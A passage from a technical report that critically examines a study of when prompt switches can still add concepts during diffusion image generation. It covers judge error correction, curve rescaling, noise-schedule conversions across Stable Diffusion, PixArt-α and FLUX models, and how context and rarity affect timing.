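If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 50% means a true rate of (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 53%, and an observed 70% means 76%. The table also includes the two judges whose judgments Elfatairy and colleagues compared with people's. The rates in its last three columns were calculated for this report.

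| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate when 50% is observed | True rate when 70% is observed | Highest rate the judge can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.90 | 0.95 | 53% | 76% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.759 | 0.944 | 63% | 92% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.972 | 0.601 | 18% | 53% | 97% |

The "reliable" level of 70% would mean that the concept was present for 92% of seeds if the judge had the error rates of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but for little more than half if it had those of InternVL3-8B. These rates come from different pictures and questions, so they can't be used to correct the published curves, but they show that the choice of judge could matter more than the differences between many concepts.

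Judge errors shift both crossing times. For the judge in the invented example, true rates of 50% and 70% appear as 47.5% and 64.5%. On the average curve for accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the corrected τ50 would be about 0.52 instead of 0.53, and the corrected τ70 about 0.60 instead of 0.62. The correction also shrinks the band width W by 15%, because judge errors flatten the curve. These shifts are smaller than the sampling error from 100 seeds on a single pair of prompts, but adding seeds reduces only the sampling error.

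The seed filter complicates the correction because it also removes seeds whose base picture gets a false yes from the judge. After a very late switch, the picture is almost the same as the base picture, so the judge again answers no. False yeses are therefore rarer after late switches than the judge's specificity on ordinary pictures implies. At τ = 0, where the observed rate is zero, the formula with the invented judge's error rates gives a true rate of −6%, which is impossible. A researcher would have to measure the judge's errors on switched pictures, separately for early, middle and late switches.

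That requires human labels, but not many. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled items were enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. At 200 pictures for each of the 17 templates, people would label 3,400 pictures, compared with about 4 million generated per model. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) similarly compared four candidate judges with expert labels on 2,400 outputs before choosing one. Agreement with the experts ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 on the same scale from chance to perfect.

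"Elegant" may have no single right answer to measure the judge against. Sammani and colleagues propose adding a viewpoint to the question, such as "In Eastern Asia, would this image be considered elegant?" This makes the question more specific, but the answer is still the judge's guess about what people there would think. A researcher could compare the judge's answers with the share of people on a panel from the region who find each picture elegant.

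### Curves that start at 80%

With Qwen2.5-VL 3B as the judge, the curves for "creative" and "art" reach only about 0.8. The diffusion model may fail to make a creative picture from about a fifth of the seeds, or the judge may fail to recognise some of the creative pictures the model makes.

A ceiling of 80% changes what the fixed thresholds measure. A success rate of 70% is then seven-eighths of the highest rate the concept can reach, so τ70 depends on some of the last seeds that can succeed. With a ceiling of 100%, 30% of the seeds that can succeed are still above that threshold. The concept with the lower ceiling therefore tends to get a higher τ70, even if its successful seeds accept the new prompt just as late in generation.

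One remedy is to rescale each curve between its floor and its ceiling:

rescaled(τ) = (C(τ) − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The result runs from 0 to 1 for every concept. With seed filtering the floor is zero, so this amounts to dividing by the ceiling. In the invented example below, the ceiling is 100% for a scarf and 60% for a monocle.

| Switch at τ | Scarf | Monocle | Scarf, rescaled | Monocle, rescaled |
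|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30% | 24% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 40% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the original curves, the scarf reaches 50% at τ = 0.50 and the monocle at 0.60, so it seems the scarf can be added later. After rescaling, the monocle reaches the halfway point at 0.45 and the order is reversed. Both orders are correct, because the two sets of curves measure different things. The original curves show the chance that an edit succeeds, which at τ = 0.5 is higher for the scarf, since it works for half the seeds. The rescaled curves count only the seeds that can ever produce the object, and among those, a switch at τ = 0.5 works for a larger share with the monocle.

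Rescaling also cancels the effect of the judge's errors on the curve without any human labels if the error rates are constant, because constant rates only stretch and shift it. The seed filter makes false yeses rarer at late switching times, so the cancellation is incomplete. The ceiling has its own sampling error, and dividing by a low ceiling magnifies the noise. Since rescaling hides how often a concept works at all, each rescaled curve needs its ceiling printed beside it.

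Rescaling would probably not change the order of the three abstract concepts. Sammani and colleagues report that "creative" and "art" start higher than "elegant" but fall below 50% much earlier in generation. "Elegant" can therefore be added the latest, and dividing by its lower ceiling should, if anything, make that difference clearer.

### Pairs with no crossing time

If the success curve for a pair of prompts peaks at 65%, its τ70 is undefined and can't be included in the average for its subcategory. The average therefore leaves out the pairs on which the model or the judge does worst.

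Suppose a subcategory has five pairs, four with a τ70 of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and one that never reaches 70%. The average over the four is 0.575. A better model gives the same four values and also brings the fifth pair to 70%, but only when the switch comes by τ = 0.90, so its average is 0.64. The better model appears to need the concept earlier, although it does at least as well on every pair.

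The two averages can also cover different pairs. If one pair has a τ50 of 0.40 and a τ70 of 0.50, and another has a τ50 of 0.80 but never reaches 70%, the average τ50 is 0.60 and the average τ70 is 0.50. Subtracting the average τ50 from the average τ70 gives a band width of −0.10, which is impossible for any single curve. Sammani and colleagues quote averages without saying how many pairs are missing, so we can't tell how much this affects their figures.

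A median avoids much of the problem. If we rank an undefined time above all the defined ones, the five pairs have a median τ70 of 0.60 under both models. This works as long as fewer than half the pairs have undefined times. Reporting the number of such pairs next to each average would also help, especially when comparing models and categories.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes can mean a large horse in the foreground or a small one behind a tree, a complete horse or one whose legs fade into the grass. Judges may be too generous with half-formed concepts like the last of these. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language judge was about as good as people at rating how well a picture fits its prompt, but too lenient about visual flaws such as glitches at the edges of objects.

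Sammani and colleagues acknowledge that the success curve does not capture a concept's strength or location, so they supplement it with attention maps from SDXL. They average the cross-attention weights for a concept word such as "horse" over all steps, before and after the switch, to get one heatmap for each switching time. Switching times with high success rates often gave clearer and more focused maps, while those with low success rates gave weaker or more scattered ones. They present this as a qualitative observation, without measurements.

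The averaging may produce part of the pattern. The base prompt doesn't contain the concept word, so there should be no attention to it before the switch. In SDXL, 32 steps remain after a switch at τ = 0.8 and 16 after a switch at τ = 0.4. If the earlier steps count as zero, the later switch gives a map half as bright even when the attention per step is the same. Averaging only over the steps after the switch would remove this effect. Even then, a bright map would show where the network used the word, but there might not be a recognisable horse there.

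For objects, a detector can measure strength and location more directly, because it outlines what it finds. A researcher could plot the horse's size against the switching time to see whether late switches produce smaller horses or only fewer. Elfatairy and colleagues' detector-based scoring system agreed with the annotators better than Qwen2.5-VL 7B did, although they had tuned its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 pictures. But a detector can't outline elegance, and it may miss a half-formed horse.

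People can also record partial outcomes if they have more than two labels. Annotators for *DifFRACT* labelled 4,099 pairs of pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. In one experiment, they had a separate label for an object that had kept its shape but lost its identity. A similar label for prompt switching would show how many failures are unchanged parks and how many contain something that is almost a horse.

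## Accessories, age and weather: comparing concepts and models

Sammani and colleagues put each concept into eight contexts, such as a river in a landscape and a river in a street, so their roughly 800 descriptions cover about 100 concepts. They tested five models released between 2022 and 2024: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev.

The order was much the same in every model. The prompt has to name style, weather, season, time of day or colour early. Gender and age group can be added as late as about the middle of generation, and accessories such as glasses can usually be added even later. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity can also be added later than age or gender. In the two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, concepts seemed to have to be in the prompt earlier than in the other three models, and the success curves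 seemed steeper.

Most of these results appear only as plots. For accessories, the paper gives average crossing times in three models. These averages exclude prompt pairs that never reach the threshold. The band widths in the last column are calculated from the same averages.

| Model | τ50 | τ70 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

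In Stable Diffusion 3.5, τ50 for physical traits is 0.69, so a trait has to be in the prompt about eight steps earlier than an accessory does.

### Whole scenes and small details

Sammani and colleagues describe the early group as global factors. A switch to winter has to change the ground, the light and the trees, while adding glasses changes only a small part of a face. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this, having followed generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from several starting noises. Composition, coarse shapes and object identity were in place while the latent was still very noisy, and later steps mainly changed texture, contours, colours and fine detail.

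Colour belongs to the early group in the prompt-switching results, even though the judge checks only whether the table has the right colour, and recolouring one table doesn't change the whole scene. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. It reports that the network's first guess at the clean picture already shows the dominant colours, the layout and the placement of objects. A table's basic colour may therefore settle early and its exact shade late. A new colour also has to replace one that already fills the whole tabletop, whereas glasses mostly cover bare skin. If this is right, both the size of the change and what the base picture already has in that place matter.

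The seed filter may also affect the order, just as it could raise the crossing time for mountains. A model prompted for a landscape will probably draw daylight, so the filter would discard most seeds for "day". The filter wouldn't explain a high crossing time for snow, because fewer landscapes contain it.

It is still plausible that different requests have different deadlines within one model. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) found something similar in diffusion models that write text. In its experiment, guidance ran from the start of generation and stopped at one of seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through. The earliest point at which guidance could safely stop varied widely between prompts. Choosing that point separately for each prompt beat the best single cutoff by 9.5 percentage points for keyword requirements, 11.9 for length and 13.4 for sentiment.

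That experiment measured when guidance could stop, not when a new concept can enter, but its definition of a deadline is worth borrowing. A changeover point counted as safe only if every later point on the grid was safe too. This rule prevented one lucky result from setting the deadline, which can happen with Sammani and colleagues' crossing times.

### Converting τ to an amount of noise

Comparing two models on the τ axis is harder than comparing two concepts in one model, because schedules remove noise at different rates. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes time in a diffusion model as only a proxy for the signal-to-noise ratio. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) aligns diffusion and rectified-flow models by the logarithm of that ratio because their time scales don't match.

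For prompt switching, it is easier to use the noise-to-signal ratio r, the weight on the noise divided by the weight on the picture. At r = 1 the two have equal weight, and a larger r means a noisier latent. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL,

r = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t)

which is one over the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio that *Chameleon* (2026) gives for Stable Diffusion's schedule. Both models come with settings in which β rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, with its square root growing by equal amounts. At τ = 0.46, ᾱ is then about 0.33, so the τ50 for accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1 corresponds to r = 1.41. For SDXL, τ = 0.41 gives r = 1.20. These conversions, and the others in this section, are our own arithmetic and don't appear in the paper.

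Stable Diffusion 3.5 mixes picture and noise with weights 1 − t and t, so the noise-to-picture ratio is r = t / (1 − t). If τ is the same as t, a crossing time of 0.53 gives r = 0.53 / 0.47 = 1.13. By this calculation, Stable Diffusion 3.5 can still accept an accessory at a slightly lower noise level than SDXL can, so it is the last of the three models to stop accepting one instead of the first.

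But τ may not equal t. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 use a shifted schedule, which spends more of its steps at high noise. Esser and colleagues introduced the shift because larger pictures need more noise to hide the same content. Averaging the pixels that show the same patch of sky cancels much of the noise, and a larger picture has more such pixels. Esser and colleagues tried several amounts of shift, asked people which pictures they preferred, and settled on 3 for 1024 by 1024 pixels.

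Write u for the share of steps left, s for the shift and σ for the noise level, meaning the weight on the noise. Then

σ = s·u / (1 + (s − 1)·u)

This rearranges to σ / (1 − σ) = s · u / (1 − u), so the shift multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by s. If 0.53 is the share of steps left and s = 3, then σ = 1.59 / 2.06 = 0.77 and r is about 3.4, three times the value from the other calculation.

| Accessories in | r at τ50 | r at τ70 | Steps left at τ50 |
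|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 1.20 | 1.79 | 41% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if τ is the noise level | 1.13 | 1.63 | 27% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if τ is the share of steps left | 3.4 | 4.9 | 53% |

If τ is the noise level, a prompt switch can add accessories later in Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in the other two models, whether we measure by noise or by steps. If τ is the share of steps left, the switch must come earlier than in the other models by both measures. So for accessories, the claim that rectified-flow models stop responding to prompt switches earlier depends on which definition of τ is used.

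### What the axis probably shows

Sammani and colleagues define the timestep after k of T steps as

t_k = 1000 − k · (1000 / T)

and divide it by 1,000 to get τ. They apply this equation to all the models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its 50 steps. Taken literally, it makes τ the share of steps left.

They also say they kept each Stable Diffusion model's original scheduler. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the two statements conflict if t is the timestep that the network receives. In Hugging Face's diffusers library, which many researchers use to run these models, the scheduler for rectified flow lists its timesteps as 1,000 times the noise level after the shift. A program that read those timesteps and divided them by 1,000 would plot the noise level instead.

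The spacing of the points on a Stable Diffusion 3.5 curve could settle the question. If the equation is right, every step covers 0.02 of τ. If the program plotted noise levels with a shift of 3, the first step would cover about 0.007 and the last about 0.058, so the points would be closer together at high τ. The published code should settle it too.

Given the equation, time more likely means the share of steps left, which supports Sammani and colleagues. Stable Diffusion 3.5 would then close for accessories at more than twice the noise-to-signal ratio of Stable Diffusion 2.1. We should be less confident in this than Sammani and colleagues are, because the other reading would overturn some of the results in the plots. Under it, a crossing time of 0.50 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same noise-to-signal ratio as 0.62 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A rectified-flow model could therefore appear to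 close a tenth of the axis earlier but actually close at a lower noise level.

The other two models need their own conversions. PixArt-α's released settings use the evenly rising β of Ho and colleagues, which makes the picture fade faster. At τ = 0.5, r is 3.4 in PixArt-α, compared with 1.6 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, so τ values aren't directly comparable even among the three ordinary diffusion models.

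FLUX.1-dev changes its shift with picture size. According to *TIDE* (2026), a setting called μ rises linearly from 0.5 at 256 image tokens to 1.15 at 4,096. The shift multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio r by e^μ, which is 1.65 at 256 tokens and 3.16 at 4,096. With half the steps left, r is 1.9 for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (1,024 tokens) and 3.2 for one of 1024 by 1024 (4,096 tokens). A FLUX.1-dev crossing time given as a share of steps therefore means little without the picture size.

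A different sampler schedule can cause the same trouble in an ordinary diffusion model. NVIDIA gives a ten-step schedule for Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose first timesteps are 999, 850, 736, 645 and 545. With half the steps left, the timestep is 455, which is less than half of the initial 999.

### How much steeper are the rectified-flow curves?

Sammani and colleagues report that rectified-flow models have narrower bands in every category. For accessories, the band is a quarter narrower in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (W = 0.09) than in the other two models (W = 0.12).

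Most of this difference disappears when we measure the band by its noise-to-signal ratio. Between τ70 and τ50, this ratio falls by a factor of 1.45 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 1.49 in SDXL and 1.50 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, the band is only 7% to 9% narrower in Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in the other two models.

This result doesn't depend on how we read τ. The shift multiplies r by 3 at both crossing times, so the ratio between the two values of r stays the same. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes such a shift as adding a constant to the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which moves a curve sideways without changing its width.

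The band covers six steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, just under five in SDXL and between four and four and a half in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The difference is useful to someone choosing a step, but it is less than one step between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The conversions are approximate because converting an average isn't quite the same as averaging the converted times. For τ50 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the standard deviation across pairs is 0.05, the error is about 2%. Accessories may also be a poor guide to the other categories, since Sammani and colleagues single them out as an exception within Stable Diffusion 3.5. A fair test of the steepness claim would convert the crossing times for every pair of prompts in all 17 subcategories.

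### Guidance and the other differences between the models

When comparing models, their other differences are a bigger worry than chance, which alone probably doesn't explain gaps of 0.05 to 0.12. A typical subcategory has about 47 pairs of prompts, so with a standard deviation of 0.05 across pairs, the standard error of the average would be under 0.01 if the pairs were independent.

Guidance is the first setting to compare because it multiplies the gap between the predictions for two prompts at every step. Sammani and colleagues used the released settings without giving the numbers, and released settings can vary by source. Replicate's *stability-ai/stable-diffusion-3.5-medium* page sets the guidance scale to 5 by default, while an example for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* uses 7.0. If both follow the usual convention, in which 1 means no amplification,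 the higher setting gives a new prompt a 40% stronger push at each step.

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1-dev to imitate a guided model, so it takes the guidance strength as an input and normally makes one prediction per step. Without a separate prediction for the empty prompt, the usual guidance formula doesn't directly apply. Negative guidance before the switch would therefore need an extra mechanism that the Stable Diffusion models don't need.

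Stronger guidance doesn't necessarily make it possible to add a concept later in generation, because it strengthens the base prompt before the switch as well as the concept prompt after it. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested early and late guidance separately. Pictures varied less when guidance was high early and low late than with the opposite schedule. In the test of late guidance, generations started from identical noise, were given small random disturbances partway through and then continued with either low or high guidance. High guidance suppressed the disturbances, leaving the finished pictures nearly indistinguishable.

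Strong guidance under the base prompt could therefore commit the picture to a typical bare-faced person sooner. After the switch, strong guidance might amplify a faint trace of glasses or pull the picture back towards the nearest typical face. The experiment didn't change prompts, so finding out which effect is stronger would require varying the guidance separately before and after a switch.

The models also encode the prompt differently. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has one text encoder and SDXL has two, while Hugging Face lists three for Stable Diffusion 3. According to *FullFlow* (2026), FLUX.1-dev processes tokens from the T5 encoder alongside the image and also uses a single CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt. Unlike the left-to-right encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, T5 uses context from both directions, so adding "old" can also change the vectors of the words before it.

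PixArt-α helps to separate two of these differences because it has a transformer, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev do, but is an ordinary diffusion model. Sammani and colleagues group it with SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as having less steep curves, which suggests that a transformer alone doesn't make the curves steep. This comparison has the same axis problem as the others, and one model isn't enough to generalize about a whole design.

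Differences in image size and latent space make even the noise-to-signal ratio harder to compare across models. By Esser and colleagues' reasoning, the same ratio hides less of a larger image. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images at 768 pixels a side and the others at 1,024, its ratio of 1.41 would correspond to about 1.9 at the larger size. The three models rank in the same order under both readings of τ.

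The latents also differ in how many numbers they store at each location, with 4 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL and 16 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. If those 16 numbers carry overlapping information, the same amount of noise may hide less of the picture. No simple formula corrects for this, so r is an imperfect common scale, though still better than τ.

### Comparisons that hold up

The order of concepts within one model is the safest result. Converting τ to noise preserves the order of times, so physical traits close before accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5 on either axis. The sampler, guidance and text encoder are also the same for both concepts. The seed filter and the judge can still bias the comparison, but the gap of about eight steps is much larger than the judge-related shifts calculated for accessories.

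The claim that the order is similar in all five models is nearly as safe, because it requires only ranking the concepts within each model. It is also more informative than any single ranking, since a quirk of one text encoder or schedule probably wouldn't produce the same order in all of them.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL share a noise schedule, so their crossing times can be compared directly. Accessories can be added later in SDXL, with a crossing time of 0.41 compared with 0.46 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This seems to conflict with Sammani and colleagues' description of Stable Diffusion 2.1 as more flexible late in generation, although they base that on several categories. Guidance, picture size, step count and text encoders could each explain the difference.

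The comparison between rectified-flow and diffusion models is the weakest. Readers need to know what τ means and the values of the shift and guidance strength to interpret it. Even with this information, they can't isolate rectified flow as the cause of a difference. That would require training two networks with the same architecture, data and text encoders, one as a rectified-flow model and the other as an ordinary diffusion model.

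### Newer models and fewer steps

Recent work on other problems gives some idea of how well a switching time transfers. *Semantic-First* (2026) looked for the best time to add random variation when training FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw emotional pictures. With 25 steps, it used steps 20 to 23 by default, and it warns that this window is specific to that step count and noise schedule. A switching step taken from a success curve should likewise be reported as specific to the step count and noise schedule used.

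Two methods for models that need only a few steps rely on the first step to fix much of the composition. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) runs the original slow model for the first step or steps and a fast version for the rest, to recover variety that the fast version has lost. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation* trains the first step of a fast model to keep variety and the later steps to improve quality. Neither switches prompts, so they don't show how late a new prompt can still add a concept to a fast model's image.

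A success curve for a four-step model would have very few points. If τ is the fraction of steps left, the prompt can change only at τ = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, since the picture is finished at τ = 0. With a shift of 3, the noise-to-signal ratio drops from 9 to 3 in the step from 0.75 to 0.5. If nothing else changed, two concepts with crossing times of 0.53 and 0.62 in a slow model would both have a measured crossing time of 0.75. Differences between accessories and age groups could disappear because there are too few times to switch the prompt.

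### A test of the rectified-flow claim

A better comparison would choose switching times by noise-to-signal ratio, for example r = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, and use the nearest step in each model. It would keep the same prompts and judge, and repeat the curve at each combination of three guidance strengths and three step counts. With 100 seeds, each combination needs 600 pictures per pair of prompts. All nine need 5,400, slightly more than one full curve on a 50-step model.

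Stable Diffusion 3.5 also allows a cleaner experiment, because a user can change the shift without retraining the network. Suppose the published τ50 of 0.53 for accessories is a share of steps left, and someone repeats the measurement with s = 1 instead of 3. If the amount of noise sets the deadline, the crossing should stay at r = 3.4 and move to τ = 0.77. If the number of remaining steps sets it, the crossing should stay near τ = 0.53. These predictions are 12 steps apart, so a few hundred pictures for each of several accessories should be enough to tell them apart.

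## A horse in a living room: context and combined concepts

In SDXL, a prompt switch can add a cat to a living room later in generation than it can add a horse. Sammani and colleagues found this by comparing success curves across different scenes and concepts. The table lists some of their other cases.

| Concept | Scene where it can enter later | Scene where the prompt has to name it earlier |
|---|---|---|
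| Baby | Playground | Bus stop |
| Teenager | Bus stop | Playground |
| Scrubs | Hospital | Street |
| Suit | Street | Hospital |
| Animals (average) | Countryside | Living room |
| Image styles (average) | Kitchen interior | Bowl of fruit |

Gender also has to be in the prompt earlier for uncommon combinations, such as a female football player or a male cashier. Sammani and colleagues infer from these cases the general rule that a concept has to be in the prompt earlier if it is unusual in its context.

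The result for style doesn't fit the rule well. With a bowl of fruit, the success rate falls to about zero by τ = 0.5, while in a kitchen, switching the prompt can still introduce a new style after that. Fruit bowls are a traditional subject for painters, so the rule should, if anything, predict the opposite.

Sammani and colleagues also say that unusual pairings often have a larger band width W, "unless model capacity compresses" it. Because of that exception, the rule is consistent with both wide and narrow bands, so only its claim about crossing times is testable.

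### Choosing the pairs and measuring unusualness

The 95% Wilson intervals around the curves account for variation between seeds, but not for how the examples were chosen. Sammani and colleagues call some of the cases "representative" but don't explain how they picked them. Eight contexts give 28 comparisons per concept, or about 2,800 for 100 concepts. Even if context had no effect, about 140 of these would differ at the 5% significance level at any one switching time (calculated here). The gap between countryside and living room is more convincing than the individual comparisons because it averages over all the animals.

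They also report no independent measure of unusualness. They reasonably call a playground a more natural setting for a baby than a bus stop, but babies wait at bus stops with their parents every day. If the results for teenagers had been reversed, someone could have explained them by saying that playgrounds are full of young people.

A fair test would rate all 800 descriptions before anyone looked at the curves. The ratings could come from people, or from counts of how often training captions mention both the concept and the scene. They could also come from the seed filter, which already checks how often the base prompt produces the concept by itself, but that count can't distinguish between concepts that never appear unprompted, such as a horse and a giraffe in a living room. Under any of these measures, the rule predicts that a concept's crossing time will be higher in contexts where it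 is rarer.

### Why a horse might be harder to add than a cat

Photographs rarely show horses in living rooms, so the network's predictions may keep pulling the latent back towards an ordinary room. If so, any animal rarely seen in living rooms should need an early switch, whatever its size.

The room may also lack space for a horse. Halfway through generation, the latent may already contain a sofa, a table and a rug. A cat fits on the sofa, but a horse needs much of the floor. If space matters, a large dog should also need an early switch, even though dogs are common in living rooms, and a hedgehog could be added about as late as a cat.

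A lower ceiling for the horse could produce the same gap without any difference in timing. If so, rescaling each curve by its own ceiling should remove the gap.

The seed filter and negative guidance also affect the two animals differently. The filter should discard more seeds for cats than for horses, and the remaining seeds may be less likely to produce cats, which would hide part of the gap. But if negative guidance stops at the switch, a cat may appear even without the new prompt, which would widen the gap. This problem could be severe for gender. If SDXL draws nearly every football player as a man, the curve for "male" depends on a few unusual seeds or on negative guidance, while the curve for "female" uses almost every seed.

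The results for the baby and the teenager suggest another explanation, which Sammani and colleagues don't discuss. A person in a playground may often be a small child, who needs little change to become a baby. A person at a bus stop is more likely to be an adult, who is closer to a teenager. If so, how late the switch works depends on how much the person has to change, and may not depend on how unusual the final scene is. A researcher could test this with the existing pictures by having the judge sort the playground seeds by whether the base picture shows a child or an adult, then comparing how late "baby" still works in each group.

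For the living room, an experiment with four animals would distinguish between most of the explanations. It would use no negative guidance and only seeds whose base picture contains none of these animals. Each curve would then be rescaled by its ceiling.

| If the cause is | Hedgehog compared with cat | Large dog compared with cat | Horse compared with cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improbable pairing | Needs an earlier switch | About the same | Needs an earlier switch |
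| Lack of space | About the same | Needs an earlier switch | Needs an earlier switch |
| A lower ceiling | About the same | About the same | About the same |

Using the same seeds for all four animals removes the unequal filtering. If the gap between cat and horse then differs from the gap under the usual procedure, the filter or the negative guidance caused the difference. With six switching times and 100 seeds, the experiment needs 2,400 pictures, compared with 4,000 for one full SDXL curve.

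### Drawing rare combinations by changing the prompt over time

Some rare combinations fail even when the prompt includes them from the first step. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, give examples from the video model Mochi, which generated a beach without snow for "a snowy beach with waves" and a daytime rainbow for "a rainbow at night in the sky". When they replaced the unusual part of a prompt with its most common alternative, the videos closely matched those from the original prompt. This supports both the improbable pairing and the lower ceiling as explanations, although the evidence comes from video models and the prompts did not change during generation.

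The network may be able to draw the combination even when the ceiling is low. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2024) reports that carefully chosen seeds can produce rare concepts correctly. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, 2025) produced them by increasing the variance of the text vectors inside the network.

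Park, Kim and colleagues changed the prompt over time instead in *Rare-to-Frequent* (2024). They first asked Stable Diffusion 3 for many kinds of flower-patterned animals. The pictures matched the prompt less well when the animal's name was rare in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned pictures. Accuracy rose considerably when they used "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps and then switched to the intended animal. The word counts cover only the animal's name, so they don't show how rare each combination is.

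For these animals, switching shortly after the start worked better than using the final prompt throughout. A success curve with the bear as its base prompt should therefore rise at first as the switch moves later, so its maximum would not be at τ = 1. The same approach could help with the horse. If the base prompt is "a living room with a large dog", the half-finished room already has a space of roughly the right size. If the model can add a horse to this room much later than to an ordinary living room, that would suggest the obstacle was a lack of space or of a suitable shape to start from.

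In the full method, GPT-4o replaces the rare noun with a more common one, for example changing "a hairy frog" to "a hairy animal". The image model switches between the two prompts at every step, then uses only the original. GPT-4o also rates how much visual detail the concept needs, from 1 to 5, and this rating determines whether the alternation ends at τ = 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. When Park and colleagues tried fixed stopping points, alternating for 5 or 10 of the 50 steps worked better for unusual shapes, while alternating for longer worked better for properties and textures.

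They tested the method with one seed on RareBench, their own set of 320 prompts in eight categories. GPT-4o and people scored how well each picture matched its prompt. The table shows the scores for four categories and the average of all eight. The human averages were calculated for this report.

| Category | SD 3, GPT-4o score | With alternation, GPT-4o score | SD 3, human score | With alternation, human score |
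|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 49.4 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.3 |
| Shape | 76.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Texture | 53.1 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Action | 71.9 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| All eight | 61.5 | 75.7 | 67.0 | 73.7 |

The average improvement is 14 points according to GPT-4o but only 7 according to people. Here too, rewording alone raised the scores. Prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o and kept fixed during generation scored 85.6 for actions, higher than with alternation, but only 64.4 for properties, well below the 89.4 with alternation.

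Later work tries to choose the switching time better. Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost*, describe a switch from "a horned animal" to "a horned elephant". Switching too early can lose the horns, and switching too late can lose the elephant. Their program compares the network's predictions for the current and next prompts, s₁ and s₂, by computing

δ = ‖s₁ − s₂‖ / ‖s₁‖

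and switches once δ falls below a threshold, when the two prompts push the latent in similar directions.

In *ADAPT*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) chose when to switch prompts based on the network's attention to each word, and also changed the text vectors. Together these changes raised the RareBench average to 83.1, but when they tested the parts separately, the new timing added only 0.9 to 2.7 points. Scores for the same method also vary between papers. *Rare-to-Frequent* averages 62.1 in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026), about 14 points less than Park and colleagues reported, so a difference of a few points between papers is weak evidence that one schedule is better.

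### Adding two concepts with one switch

Sammani and colleagues also tested adding two concepts with one switch. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they switched from the base prompt to a prompt with both concepts and compared each concept's success curve with its curve when added alone. In four of the five pairs they show, including "coat" with "snowy" and "female" with "Asian", adding the second concept hardly changed the curve for the first. The exception was "female" with "sketch", where both concepts could be added later together than either could alone.

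"A sketch of a woman" may be a more familiar caption than "a sketch of a person", which would fit the idea that common combinations are easier to add. A sketch may also have so little detail that the judge counts a slight change in the hair as a woman. Sammani and colleagues don't say whether the single and joint curves used the same filtered seeds, so different seeds could explain part of the difference. A control prompt with a neutral second word, such as "a sketch of a tall person", would show whether the difference is specific to "female".

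The judge still answers a separate question for each of these curves, one about "female" and one about "sketch", so neither curve measures how often both appear in the same picture. If 60% of the pictures show a woman and 60% are sketches after a switch at some τ, the share that are sketches of women could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It would be 36% if the two outcomes were statistically independent, but matching single and joint curves don't establish independence. They show only that each concept's success rate barely depends on whether the prompt also names the other.

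A joint score could be computed from the existing pictures. For each one, the program would record whether the judge found both concepts, only the first, only the second or neither. The share with both gives a joint success curve with its own τ50, which can't be lower than the τ50 of either concept under the same prompt. The other three counts would show which concept is missing when the combination fails, such as whether a failed horned elephant is an elephant without horns or a horned animal that isn't an elephant.

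### What "age locks in mid-generation" leaves out

Sammani and colleagues say that age is typically fixed around the middle of generation, but this average over five age groups and several scenes can hide large differences. They report that the average age curves for two contexts lie close together. However, a baby can be introduced later in generation in the playground than at the bus stop, while the reverse is true for a teenager, and opposite shifts like these cancel in an average.

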